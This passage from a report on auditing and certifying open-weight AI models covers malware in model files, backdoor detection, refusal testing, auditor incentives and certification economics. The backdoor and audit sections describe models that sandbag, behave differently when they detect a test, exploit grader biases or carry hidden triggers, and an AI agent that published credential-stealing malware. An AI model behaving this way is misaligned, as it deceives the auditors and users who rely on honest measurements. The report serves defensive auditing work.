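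These weaknesses matter less to a certifier than to a company looking for stolen models, because someone trying to pass off a model under its parent's certificate wants the auditor to find the parent, whereas a thief wants to hide it. The easiest way to pass a lineage test is to start from the certified model and modify it, for example by removing its refusals, in which case the test would correctly identify the parent even though the modified model is dangerous.

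### When a certificate carries over

Suppose an auditor has certified the base model from which the dental firm started. The certifier could apply these rules to later versions:

| Version | What the auditor can establish | The base model's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on another page | Every hash matches | Carries over |
| The firm's dental model | The hashes differ, but a comparison of weights supports the declared parent | Lapses; the dental model needs its own audit |
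| Merge of the dental model and a storytelling model | The approximate share of each parent | Lapses |
| 4-bit copy of the base model | Repeating the conversion gives the same numbers | Needs a partial retest |
| 4-bit copy of the merge | The same | Has already lapsed, so the copy needs its own audit |

The auditor can use the lineage test to decide where to look for inherited problems in the dental model, but it can't replace the safety tests. A process claim remains valid after the fine-tuning, and so does a tampering claim if enough of its budget is left. The claims about refusals and backdoors lapse even if the firm publishes a separate adapter and leaves the base files untouched, because the clinic runs the two together.

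For the merge, an estimate that the dental model's share is 75% doesn't mean that 75% of its refusals will survive.

To check the 4-bit copy of the base model, the auditor should repeat the conversion from the certified weights, using the program and settings in the bill of materials, and compare the resulting weights with the copy's. A high similarity score is not enough, since Bin Adil and Aamir warn that at 4 bits their tool can't distinguish a rounded copy from a lightly fine-tuned model. If the weights match, the uploader has only rounded them, and the auditor needs to retest only the files and the refusals, unless the certificate will also cover backdoors. If they don't match, the auditor should treat the copy as a fine-tune.

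Warnings should pass to derivatives more readily than certificates do. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that hostile prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models do. If a researcher finds a backdoor in the certified base model, the certifier should therefore alert the makers of every known descendant, including the dental firm, and ask them to test for it. A flaw that first appears in the dental model gives no such reason to suspect the base model, so the certifier needs to know which of the two came first.

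## Designing the audit

The auditor can begin testing after recording the dental model's hashes and confirming its parent. The cheapest stage should come first, because a model with a trojan in its files fails the audit and needs no further testing. The costs below are rough estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model at $2 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3.

| Stage | Main choice | Rough cost | Typical failure | Symptom |
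|---|---|---|---|---|
| File checks | Which formats to accept | An hour or two | The scanner and the loading program read the file differently | An error, a missing result, or bytes that nothing reads |
| Behavioural tests | How many prompts, and who has seen them | A few dollars of computing, two or three days of reading | The uploader trained the model on the test | A much better score on public prompts than on secret ones |
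| Backdoor search | Which methods, and how long to look | Several days of a specialist's time | The methods find only familiar kinds of backdoor | They miss backdoors that the auditor planted |
| Tests after tampering | The attacker's budget | A few hundred dollars, plus judging | The attack was too weak | The same attack also fails on an unprotected model |
| Report | What to publish and what to keep secret | A day | The auditor leaves out failed runs | Percentages without counts |

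### File checks

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository each time the uploader changes something. One scan uses ClamAV, an antivirus program. Another, described in *Pickle Scanning*, lists the functions that a pickle file would import on loading and highlights suspicious ones. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so an auditor shouldn't read a missing badge as a pass.

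Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour.

Such mistakes happen because most scanners flag functions by name, and a harmless image model may need the same function that an attacker would use to run a command. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files. Fickling, a stricter scanner, flagged 99.6% of those it could read. Neither scanner, nor a third, could read seven test attacks packaged in ways that only the loading program could process. The two malicious models that ReversingLabs found had escaped detection in a similar way. Help Net Security reports that they used an unusual compression format and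 deliberately broken files, so the scanner stopped with an error even though the harmful instructions came before the break.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows the real loading program but records risky steps instead of carrying them out. A language model then judges what those steps would do. The scanner missed none of 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The same team assembled the test files, so an independent trial would be useful. The sample is also small enough that catching every malicious file is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

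A certifier can avoid most of this trouble by rejecting pickle files and accepting only formats that store data, such as GGUF or safetensors, but these need their own checks. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories in the Malspark scan contained GGUF files. The five malicious repositories in the scan had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged the live files. Hugging Face has since disabled the five repositories, but Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available from Ollama's library.

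Faisal dates the uploads of the two models with a hidden Windows program to 22 and 24 November, while ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says only that the account created its repositories on the 22nd. The attacker changed the chat templates on the 26th, so an auditor who read the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. But the program was in the files from the start, and the auditor could have found it by checking whether each file continued past the end of its weights. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader refuses files with such extra bytes, although a safetensors model can still come with a poisoned template.

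Sometimes the danger is in the small files around the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog reported on 24 November. An AI agent published a fake Llama model whose settings pointed the loading program to code that stole passwords. The agent tried the code on its own machine first and leaked its own keys. Five hours later the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims.

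Programs that load models normally require the user's permission before running code from a model's folder. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) found gaps in this protection in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models. The library checked for unapproved code in one step and loaded the model in a later one, so unchecked code could run. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0.

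An auditor should therefore read every text file in the folder, then open the model on an isolated computer and record which programs start and what they try to contact. These checks still won't catch malware stored elsewhere. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages that led visitors through GitHub to a malicious download on another site.

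### False alarms across a whole repository

When malicious repositories are this rare, even a very accurate scanner will mostly flag clean ones. If a scanner found all five malicious repositories and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones with GGUF files, it would flag about 226 clean repositories, and only one flag in 46 would be right. At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, there would be nearly 1,600 wrong flags.

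How much this matters depends on how long it takes to clear each flagged model. If a person can read a chat template in five minutes, 226 of them take about 19 hours, which a large repository can easily staff. If each flag instead meant a possible backdoor in the weights that took a specialist a day to investigate, the same 226 would take most of a working year.

A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean files, regardless of the first scanner's result, only two or three of the 226 false alarms will remain. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that Hugging Face sometimes marks a model dangerous when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa. But two scanners that judge functions by name will probably share many false alarms.

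Large totals of flagged models are therefore hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. We can't infer the number of attacks from that total without knowing how many of the issues were real. Malspark's count of five, by contrast, is a minimum, because the scan could only find the tricks it looked for.

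### How many prompts are enough

If a model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of requests, the chance that it gives none in *n* independent requests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random prompts is about 5%. An auditor who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* prompts without a failure is 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts.

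The student's laptop would need 12.5 hours to produce 3,000 answers, and a rented GPU would need much less. Writing 3,000 prompts that are really different is harder. Suppose an auditor writes ten requests and rewords each one 30 times. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the auditor has ten independent observations, not 300, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. The dental model in the sample certificate refused 94% of plain harmful requests but only 61% of misleading ones, and testing more plain requests would not have revealed the lower rate. Before choosing prompts, an auditor should work out who will use the model and what they are likely to ask. The clinic's users might include patients asking about painkillers and a few people trying to trick the assistant for fun.

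When the model fails on some prompts, the auditor should report a range for the true refusal rate. With 376 refusals out of 400, the 95% range is about 91% to 96%. The 4-bit copy's weakest category, misuse of medicines, had 39 refusals out of 50, for a range of 65% to 87%. That is too wide for a clinic to rely on, so the auditor should use more prompts for the categories that matter most to the people who will deploy the model.

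A low failure rate is less reassuring when users can try again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The auditor should repeat some requests many times and report the share that produced a harmful answer at least once.

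### Passing by luck

Suppose a certifier requires a model to refuse at least 90% of 400 randomly chosen prompts, and a careless developer's model would refuse 88% of all such prompts. The model has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions, each tested on a fresh set of prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. The certifier should limit the number of attempts or publish all of them.

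The false pass rate determines what a certificate is worth. In the running example, half of the 1,000 uploaders have safe models. If all of them apply, and the audit passes 95% of the safe models and has a false pass rate of 20%, it certifies 475 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. About 83% of certified models are then safe, so a certified model is worth 40 + 60 × 0.83, or about 90.

With a false pass rate of 50%, a certified model is worth 79, which is more than the 75 the dental firm could earn from a closed service. Even a mediocre audit could therefore bring the firm back to the repository if the audit cost it less than about 4. But a third of the certified models would be unsafe, so an audit good enough to stop safe uploaders from leaving could still be much too poor for a clinic to rely on.

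### Judges that make mistakes

Few auditors can read thousands of answers, so they use a language model as a judge. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If 6% of a model's answers are really harmful, the judge will report

0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 9.5%,

and about half of the failures it records will be false alarms. For a very safe model it's worse. One that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests will appear to fail about 5% of the time.

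The auditor can estimate both error rates by having people grade a random sample that includes answers the judge passed. If *m* is the measured failure rate, *a* the judge's false alarm rate and *b* its miss rate, the corrected rate is (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). In the example, this is (0.095 − 0.05)/0.75, or 6%. When failures are rare, the correction becomes unreliable, and people have to read everything the judge flags. At a 5% false alarm rate, they would read about 150 of 3,000 answers, which is a day's work.

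Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the judge records no failures in 300 prompts but misses a fifth of actual failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Using several judges doesn't solve this problem if they seldom agree, and Han and Takahashi found that theirs seldom did. A change in a model's ranking when the auditor switches judges is a sign of a bad judge.

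### Models prepared for the test

Public tests let anyone repeat an audit and compare models. They also let a careless uploader fine-tune a model to refuse the 400 public test requests while still answering similar ones. A certifier therefore also needs some held-out prompts, written to the same specification as the public ones but never shown to uploaders.

A gap between the two scores is the warning sign. For a model that refuses about 94% of both sets, with 400 prompts in each, chance will seldom produce a gap of more than about 3.4 percentage points. If the rival's model refuses 96% of the public prompts and 70% of the held-out ones, he probably trained it on the public prompts. He may have done so unintentionally, because public test questions often end up in training data. Either way, the certificate should report the held-out score.

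Open weights make it easier to keep prompts secret. An auditor who tests a closed model over the internet sends the questions to the developer's servers, whereas an auditor with the weights can run everything on an offline machine. Uploaders who resubmit often can still learn something about the prompts from a bare pass or fail, and much more from a list of failed questions. The auditor should therefore give feedback by category and replace some of the prompts regularly.

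A model can also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. An uploader might train it to refuse requests that resemble benchmark questions, and capable models can sometimes recognise a test without that training. The auditor can put the same request in two forms, one as a bare test question and one in the middle of a long, ordinary conversation about moving an appointment. If the model refuses the first far more often, the benchmark score overstates its safety.

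Tests of dangerous knowledge have the opposite problem, since a developer may want the model to look ignorant. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned several models so that some deliberately underperformed, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. This was partly because a good imitation of a weaker model gives the same answers as a weaker model. Further training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The training still gives an auditor a better measure of what the model can do, but it requires access to the weights or a developer willing to allow fine-tuning.

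### Searching for backdoors

No certificate should promise that a model has no backdoor, because of two mathematical results that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

An auditor who can only send inputs and look at the outputs can miss behavior that a malicious trainer has hidden in a model. The trainer can add a hidden check for a digital signature to a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). When small details of the input contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, so if secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, no practical amount of testing will find one. Somebody who examines the weights might still notice the signature check.

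The second result covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that the procedure starts from. Nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, provided that a certain problem related to lattice cryptography is hard. However, the proof applies to a simple model with one layer of random features and a trained layer on top. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model with dozens of trained layers.

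Real attackers have so far rarely needed such mathematics. According to ThreatRoundup, the trigger in the three models from the Malspark scan that targeted AI agents was simply the phrase "What is". An auditor may well catch the backdoors that people actually plant, even though a perfect one could escape detection.

Some recent methods run the model and wait for it to reveal its trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two, one of which feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts. On a backdoored Qwen-3, this loop found the trigger 10 times in 142 rounds, while repeating the same prompt found nothing. On another backdoored model, the loop found nothing in 200 rounds. It also produced 2 false triggers in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If that rate applied to every clean model, about 29% would show at least one false trigger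 in 200 rounds. Both false triggers came from Llama-3.2, however, so the rate probably varies a lot between models.

An auditor who has the weights may not need to run the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. The researchers had fixed the rule before building those backdoors, so they couldn't adjust it to fit them. But both test models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, have less than a twentieth as many parameters as the dental model. The rule's combined ranking also failed in eight models trained with a penalty that disturbed it, although the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights. An auditor who doesn't know which place to trust would have to investigate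 the top candidate from each one.

Full access also lets the auditor compare the model's weights with its parent's. If the parent is trustworthy, any backdoor that the dental firm's fine-tuning introduced must lie in the difference between the two, which gives the specialist much less to search. The auditor can also record the model's internal activity and look for prompts that produce unusual patterns. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that graded it, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The exercise tested only one model, and it can't show how much the weights alone contributed because the successful teams also had the training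 data.

A deployer can add a monitor that checks for triggers while the model runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for models with LoRA adapters by looking for sudden spikes of activity inside the adapter. In a test on nearly 25,000 prompts, it rejected over 96% of backdoor prompts and passed over 96% of clean ones. It still rejected roughly one clean prompt in 30, which a busy dental clinic would notice every day.

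The auditor should try all the chosen methods on copies of the dental model with planted backdoors, preferably made by a colleague who keeps the triggers secret. In the sample certificate, the methods caught 14 of 20 planted backdoors, which gives a 95% range of about 48% to 85% for the detection rate. That range applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. If the methods catch only the backdoors that resemble published examples, they will probably miss new kinds.

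Auditors need to search quantized copies separately, because an attacker can choose weights that make a model behave well at full precision and badly once they are rounded. The attack works even with the rounding methods common in GGUF files. If only the 4-bit copy misbehaves, the problem may be deliberate.

### Tests after tampering

Next, the auditor alters the model within the budget that the certificate will state. Testing a claim about accidents takes only a few fine-tuning runs, but testing one about deliberate attacks can take hundreds.

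An audit that applies nine kinds of tampering at 40 settings each, as in TamperBench, produces 360 altered models. At 20 minutes of GPU time each, they take 120 hours and cost $240. Testing each model on 400 requests would then produce 144,000 answers to judge. The auditor can avoid most of that work by trying 50 requests on every altered model and giving the full test only to the worst 20.

A good result at this stage usually means the attack was weak. The attacker's learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) may be too low to have any effect, or so high that it ruins the model. The auditor should run the same attacks on a similar model with no special protection. If that model also still refuses harmful requests, the attacks don't work and the test provides no evidence about the dental model. Every model that Hossain and colleagues tested became harmful, so an auditor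 who finds one that resists should first suspect a flaw in the test.

### Reporting results that others can check

The audit report should give the number of prompts, failures and attempts for each test, because "94% safe" could mean 376 refusals out of 400, or 47 out of 50 on the third try. It should also give the judge's error rates and the settings used to generate answers, and list the runs that went wrong and why.

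Because the weights are open, anyone can download the dental model and repeat the public tests, so nobody has to trust the auditor about those results. Publishing the held-out prompts would spoil those tests. A simple solution is to publish a hash of the prompt file with the certificate and release the file when the certificate expires. Anyone can then confirm that these were the original prompts and run them on the same weights, so an auditor who invented the results would risk exposure a year later.

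Trusted hardware can offer some assurance sooner. Certain processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The hardware hashes the program, the model and the prompts, then signs the hashes and the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. A downloader who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to confirm that this test produced this score on these weights, without seeing the prompts. The protection usually slows the test only slightly. The weak point is physical access. Researchers have extracted signing keys from server processors with fairly cheap equipment, so a certifier should prefer a machine that neither the auditor nor the uploader owns.

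An auditor can also use a cryptographic proof, which does not depend on a manufacturer. The auditor publishes a short proof that a model with a given hash produces certain answers to certain prompts, and anyone can check it without learning the prompts. Creating the proof takes much more computing than running the model. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their method needed up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving each of the 400 answers separately could therefore take up to 100 hours. That might be worthwhile for a small set of prompts about biological weapons, which an auditor may never be able to release.

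Neither method lets a downloader judge whether the prompts were any good, or stops an auditor from running 20 versions of a test and publishing only the best result. To prevent such selective publishing, the auditor has to record the hashes of the model, the prompts and the test program in a public log before the first run, and then account for every later run.

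## Paying and supervising the auditors

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose the standard requires a model to refuse 90% of harmful requests and the careless rival's model refuses 70%. An auditor who reports the 70% result probably won't get the rival's next contract.

An auditor who wants to keep a developer as a client can favor its model without being bribed. The auditor can drop the prompts that the model handled worst, pick a judge that misses more harmful answers, or write off a bad run as a technical fault, and each decision may look reasonable by itself.

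The rival can also hire several auditors and publish only the report he likes. This can work even if they are all honest. If each has a 20% chance of passing his model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, he has a 49% chance of a pass from at least one of three. Auditors who use similar prompts will make similar mistakes, so the real chance is probably lower. But once uploaders learn which auditors are lenient, they will go straight to them, and those auditors will get more business. Publishing every result helps, as it does with repeated attempts at one audit, but uploaders must then register each audit before it starts.

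### Making a false pass unprofitable

Suppose the rival would bring his auditor ten more audits at 15 each, or 150 in future fees, and would leave if his model failed. These figures use the same invented unit as the value of adoption. If the certifier catches a false pass with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*, honesty pays only if

*p* × *F* > 150.

With a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 3,000. With a 20% chance, it must exceed 750.

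An honest auditor would lose less than 150 in profit, because carrying out the ten audits would cost money. But an auditor willing to invent results can skip the work and keep the whole fee, so 150 is the safer figure to plan for.

Very large fines don't work well on small firms. If an audit firm is worth 1,000, a fine of 3,000 bankrupts it but costs its owners only 1,000. Removing the firm from the list of approved auditors may work better. An auditor with six other clients, each worth 150, would then lose another 900. That is enough to deter a false pass if the chance of being caught is 20%, but at 5% the auditor would need more than 20 other clients. Checking more audits is therefore usually better than threatening heavier fines.

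Open weights make these checks fairly conclusive, because a second auditor can test the same files. If the first auditor reported 94% refusals on 400 prompts and the second finds 80% on 400 new prompts of the same kind, the gap is almost six standard errors, too large to blame on chance. A gap of two or three points could be chance, so striking an auditor off for it would be unfair. The certifier should also count good models that an auditor wrongly failed, because otherwise auditors can protect themselves by failing every borderline case.

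### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

The best evidence on such reforms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an approved auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while taking the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all of them.

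The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed the system for them in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
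4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
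| Repeat dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in audits over repeats, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the improvement rather than differences between firms.

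About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

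Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because the regulator was much harsher with heavy polluters. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Similarly, an honest audit of the rival's model is unlikely to change his behaviour unless a failure loses him downloads or his place on the repository.

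The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but everyone under the new system started getting them at the same time. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

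A repository would find the reform harder to copy for two reasons. First, the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that plants would have paid into it. Second, the law required the plants to have audits, and around 30% still filed no report in a typical year. An uploader who dislikes the assigned auditor can go without a certificate.

### A seal that attracted worse websites

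Lax, voluntary certification may attract more bad applicants than good ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this among websites that displayed seals to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which relied mostly on what applicants said about their own practices.

Edelman measured how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he served as an advisory board member. Its software entered a new email address in each website form and counted the messages that address received. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and checked for spyware.

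| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A website seal helps only if good sites are more likely to carry it than bad ones, and the same applies to the word "safe" on model cards. Edelman found TRUSTe's seal on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site less for displaying it. The pattern remained when he controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

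A safety certificate can attract worse applicants because they have more to gain from it. Suppose a certifier passes everyone who pays 10, and downloaders who trust the certificate value a certified model from an unknown uploader at 85 instead of 70. An unknown uploader then gains 5 after paying the fee. A well-known firm whose models are already valued at 100 gains nothing, so it doesn't apply. If 300 of the 500 safe uploaders are such firms, the other 200 and all 500 unsafe uploaders buy the certificate. Only 29% of certified models are then safe, compared with half of all models.

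People should eventually stop trusting such a certificate, but this may take years. Edelman suggests that visitors judge a seal by the sites that held it earlier, so worse sites that join later benefit from the reputation of good early members. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. He judged the early members by how they behaved years later, so the trend is approximate.

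TRUSTe (2006) replied that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither claim contradicts Edelman, since most of the bad applicants may have been among the 88% that earned a seal. A better defence would be that TRUSTe certified how sites handled privacy, while SiteAdvisor mostly measured junk mail and unwanted software. Edelman answers that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

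BBBOnLine also charged applicants, up to $7,000 a year, yet its sites were less likely to be bad than sites without the seal, so charging applicants does not always leave a certifier with worse members than average. It checked applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe did. With only three bad sites among 287, however, the difference could be chance. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later stopped accepting new ones, so checks this slow would not work for a repository with millions of models.

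### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

Even a certifier that never lies may prefer to publish as little as possible. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, study a general version of this kind of market. The main assumptions are:

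1. A single certifier wants to make as much profit as possible.
2. Sellers know the quality of their products and can't change it, and buyers don't know it.
3. The certifier measures quality accurately, announces in advance what it will reveal, and keeps its word.
4. Every applicant pays the same fee, whatever the result.
5. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and assume the worst about one without a certificate.

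Suppose there are 900 models. If downloaders knew how safe each one was, 300 would be worth 40 to their uploaders, 300 worth 70, and 300 worth 100. None of the uploaders has a closed alternative. A certifier that publishes exact grades can charge 30 and sell to the best 600, or charge 60 and sell to the best 300. Either way, it earns 18,000.

The certifier earns more by giving everyone the same certificate. A certified model is then worth the average, 70, while a model without a certificate is worth 40. Each of the 900 uploaders will pay up to 30, so the certifier earns 27,000 and downloaders learn nothing. Each uploader is left with 40, the same as if all the models were unsafe.

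In the running example, the dental firm's closed service makes this strategy unprofitable. If every model were certified, a certified model would be worth 70. The firm can earn 75 from its closed service, so it and the other 499 safe uploaders would leave. The certifier does best by passing only the safe models and charging 25 for each, which brings in 12,500. Uploaders can therefore force a certifier to be informative if they have good alternatives, but not if they are hobbyists with none.

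Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but his model assumes that certifiers always tell the truth and compete over how much of it to reveal. Gujarat's auditors competed for clients and could do so by lying, and they filed false reports. A repository should therefore have a way to catch false reports before it invites more certifiers.

The assumption that quality is fixed matters too. If everyone gets the same certificate, an uploader gains nothing by making a model safer. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers can invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest.

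Changing other assumptions does not necessarily lead to full disclosure. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who don't know their product's quality, which is also true of many makers of derivative models. When these sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) also finds that a profit-maximising certifier chooses a design that leaves some information undisclosed.

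After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American reformers wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat fees in advance, so that they wouldn't earn more by giving better ratings. But Pollrich and Strausz show that a flat fee gives a profit-maximising certifier a reason to reveal less, because weak and strong applicants must both find the same price worth paying. If the fee depended on the certificate, the certifier could reveal everything and earn just as much. A repository can keep the flat fee and decide what the certifier must publish, such as the refusal counts in the sample certificate.

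### Audits of the largest developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, and would see information that the company doesn't publish. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

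| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
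| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Readers would have more reason to believe the findings of an AAL-2 audit than those of an AAL-1 audit, but those findings could include serious problems, so a high level would not mean that a company is safe. For an open-weight model, the levels matter most for claims about training and company procedures, because an auditor can test the released weights without the developer's help.

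Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose a new body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Finally, they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

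The proposal covers models whose performance is at most a year behind the best available. A large open-weight developer may meet that test, but the dental firm and most hobbyists wouldn't.

Two California bills address the problem. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require people who conduct state-mandated AI audits to enrol with a state agency. The agency would also accept reports of misconduct by auditors. The bill would affect uploaders only if another state law required them to have an audit.

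SB 813, as it stood in spring 2025, would let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over injury or property damage could use the certificate as a defence. Certification would be voluntary, and a company with customers would have much more reason to apply than a hobbyist who is unlikely to be sued. The defence would also make lenient certifiers more attractive to developers, so the attorney general would have to be willing to withdraw approval from them.

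Legislators often rewrite bills on AI audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, so an uploader should check the current text, starting with the definition of a covered developer. A threshold based on computing power or revenue would exclude most people who publish on a repository.

### Who pays for a hobbyist's audit

A hobbyist who gives models away has no income from them to spend on an audit. A full audit requires several days of a specialist's time. If each one costs $3,000, auditing all of Hugging Face's roughly three million model pages would cost about $9 billion. Auditing only the 45,000 pages (1.5%) that receive nearly all the downloads would cost about $135 million. An automated refusal test at $5 per model would cost $225,000 for those pages, but nobody would read most of the answers.

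The repository could reasonably pay for the automated tests itself, since it already scans files for malware. The people who deploy a model have the best reason to pay for a full audit, but each of them would rather let someone else pay. If one dental clinic pays $3,000 and the auditor publishes the results, every other clinic gets them free. A hundred clinics could instead pool $30 each and choose the auditor together.

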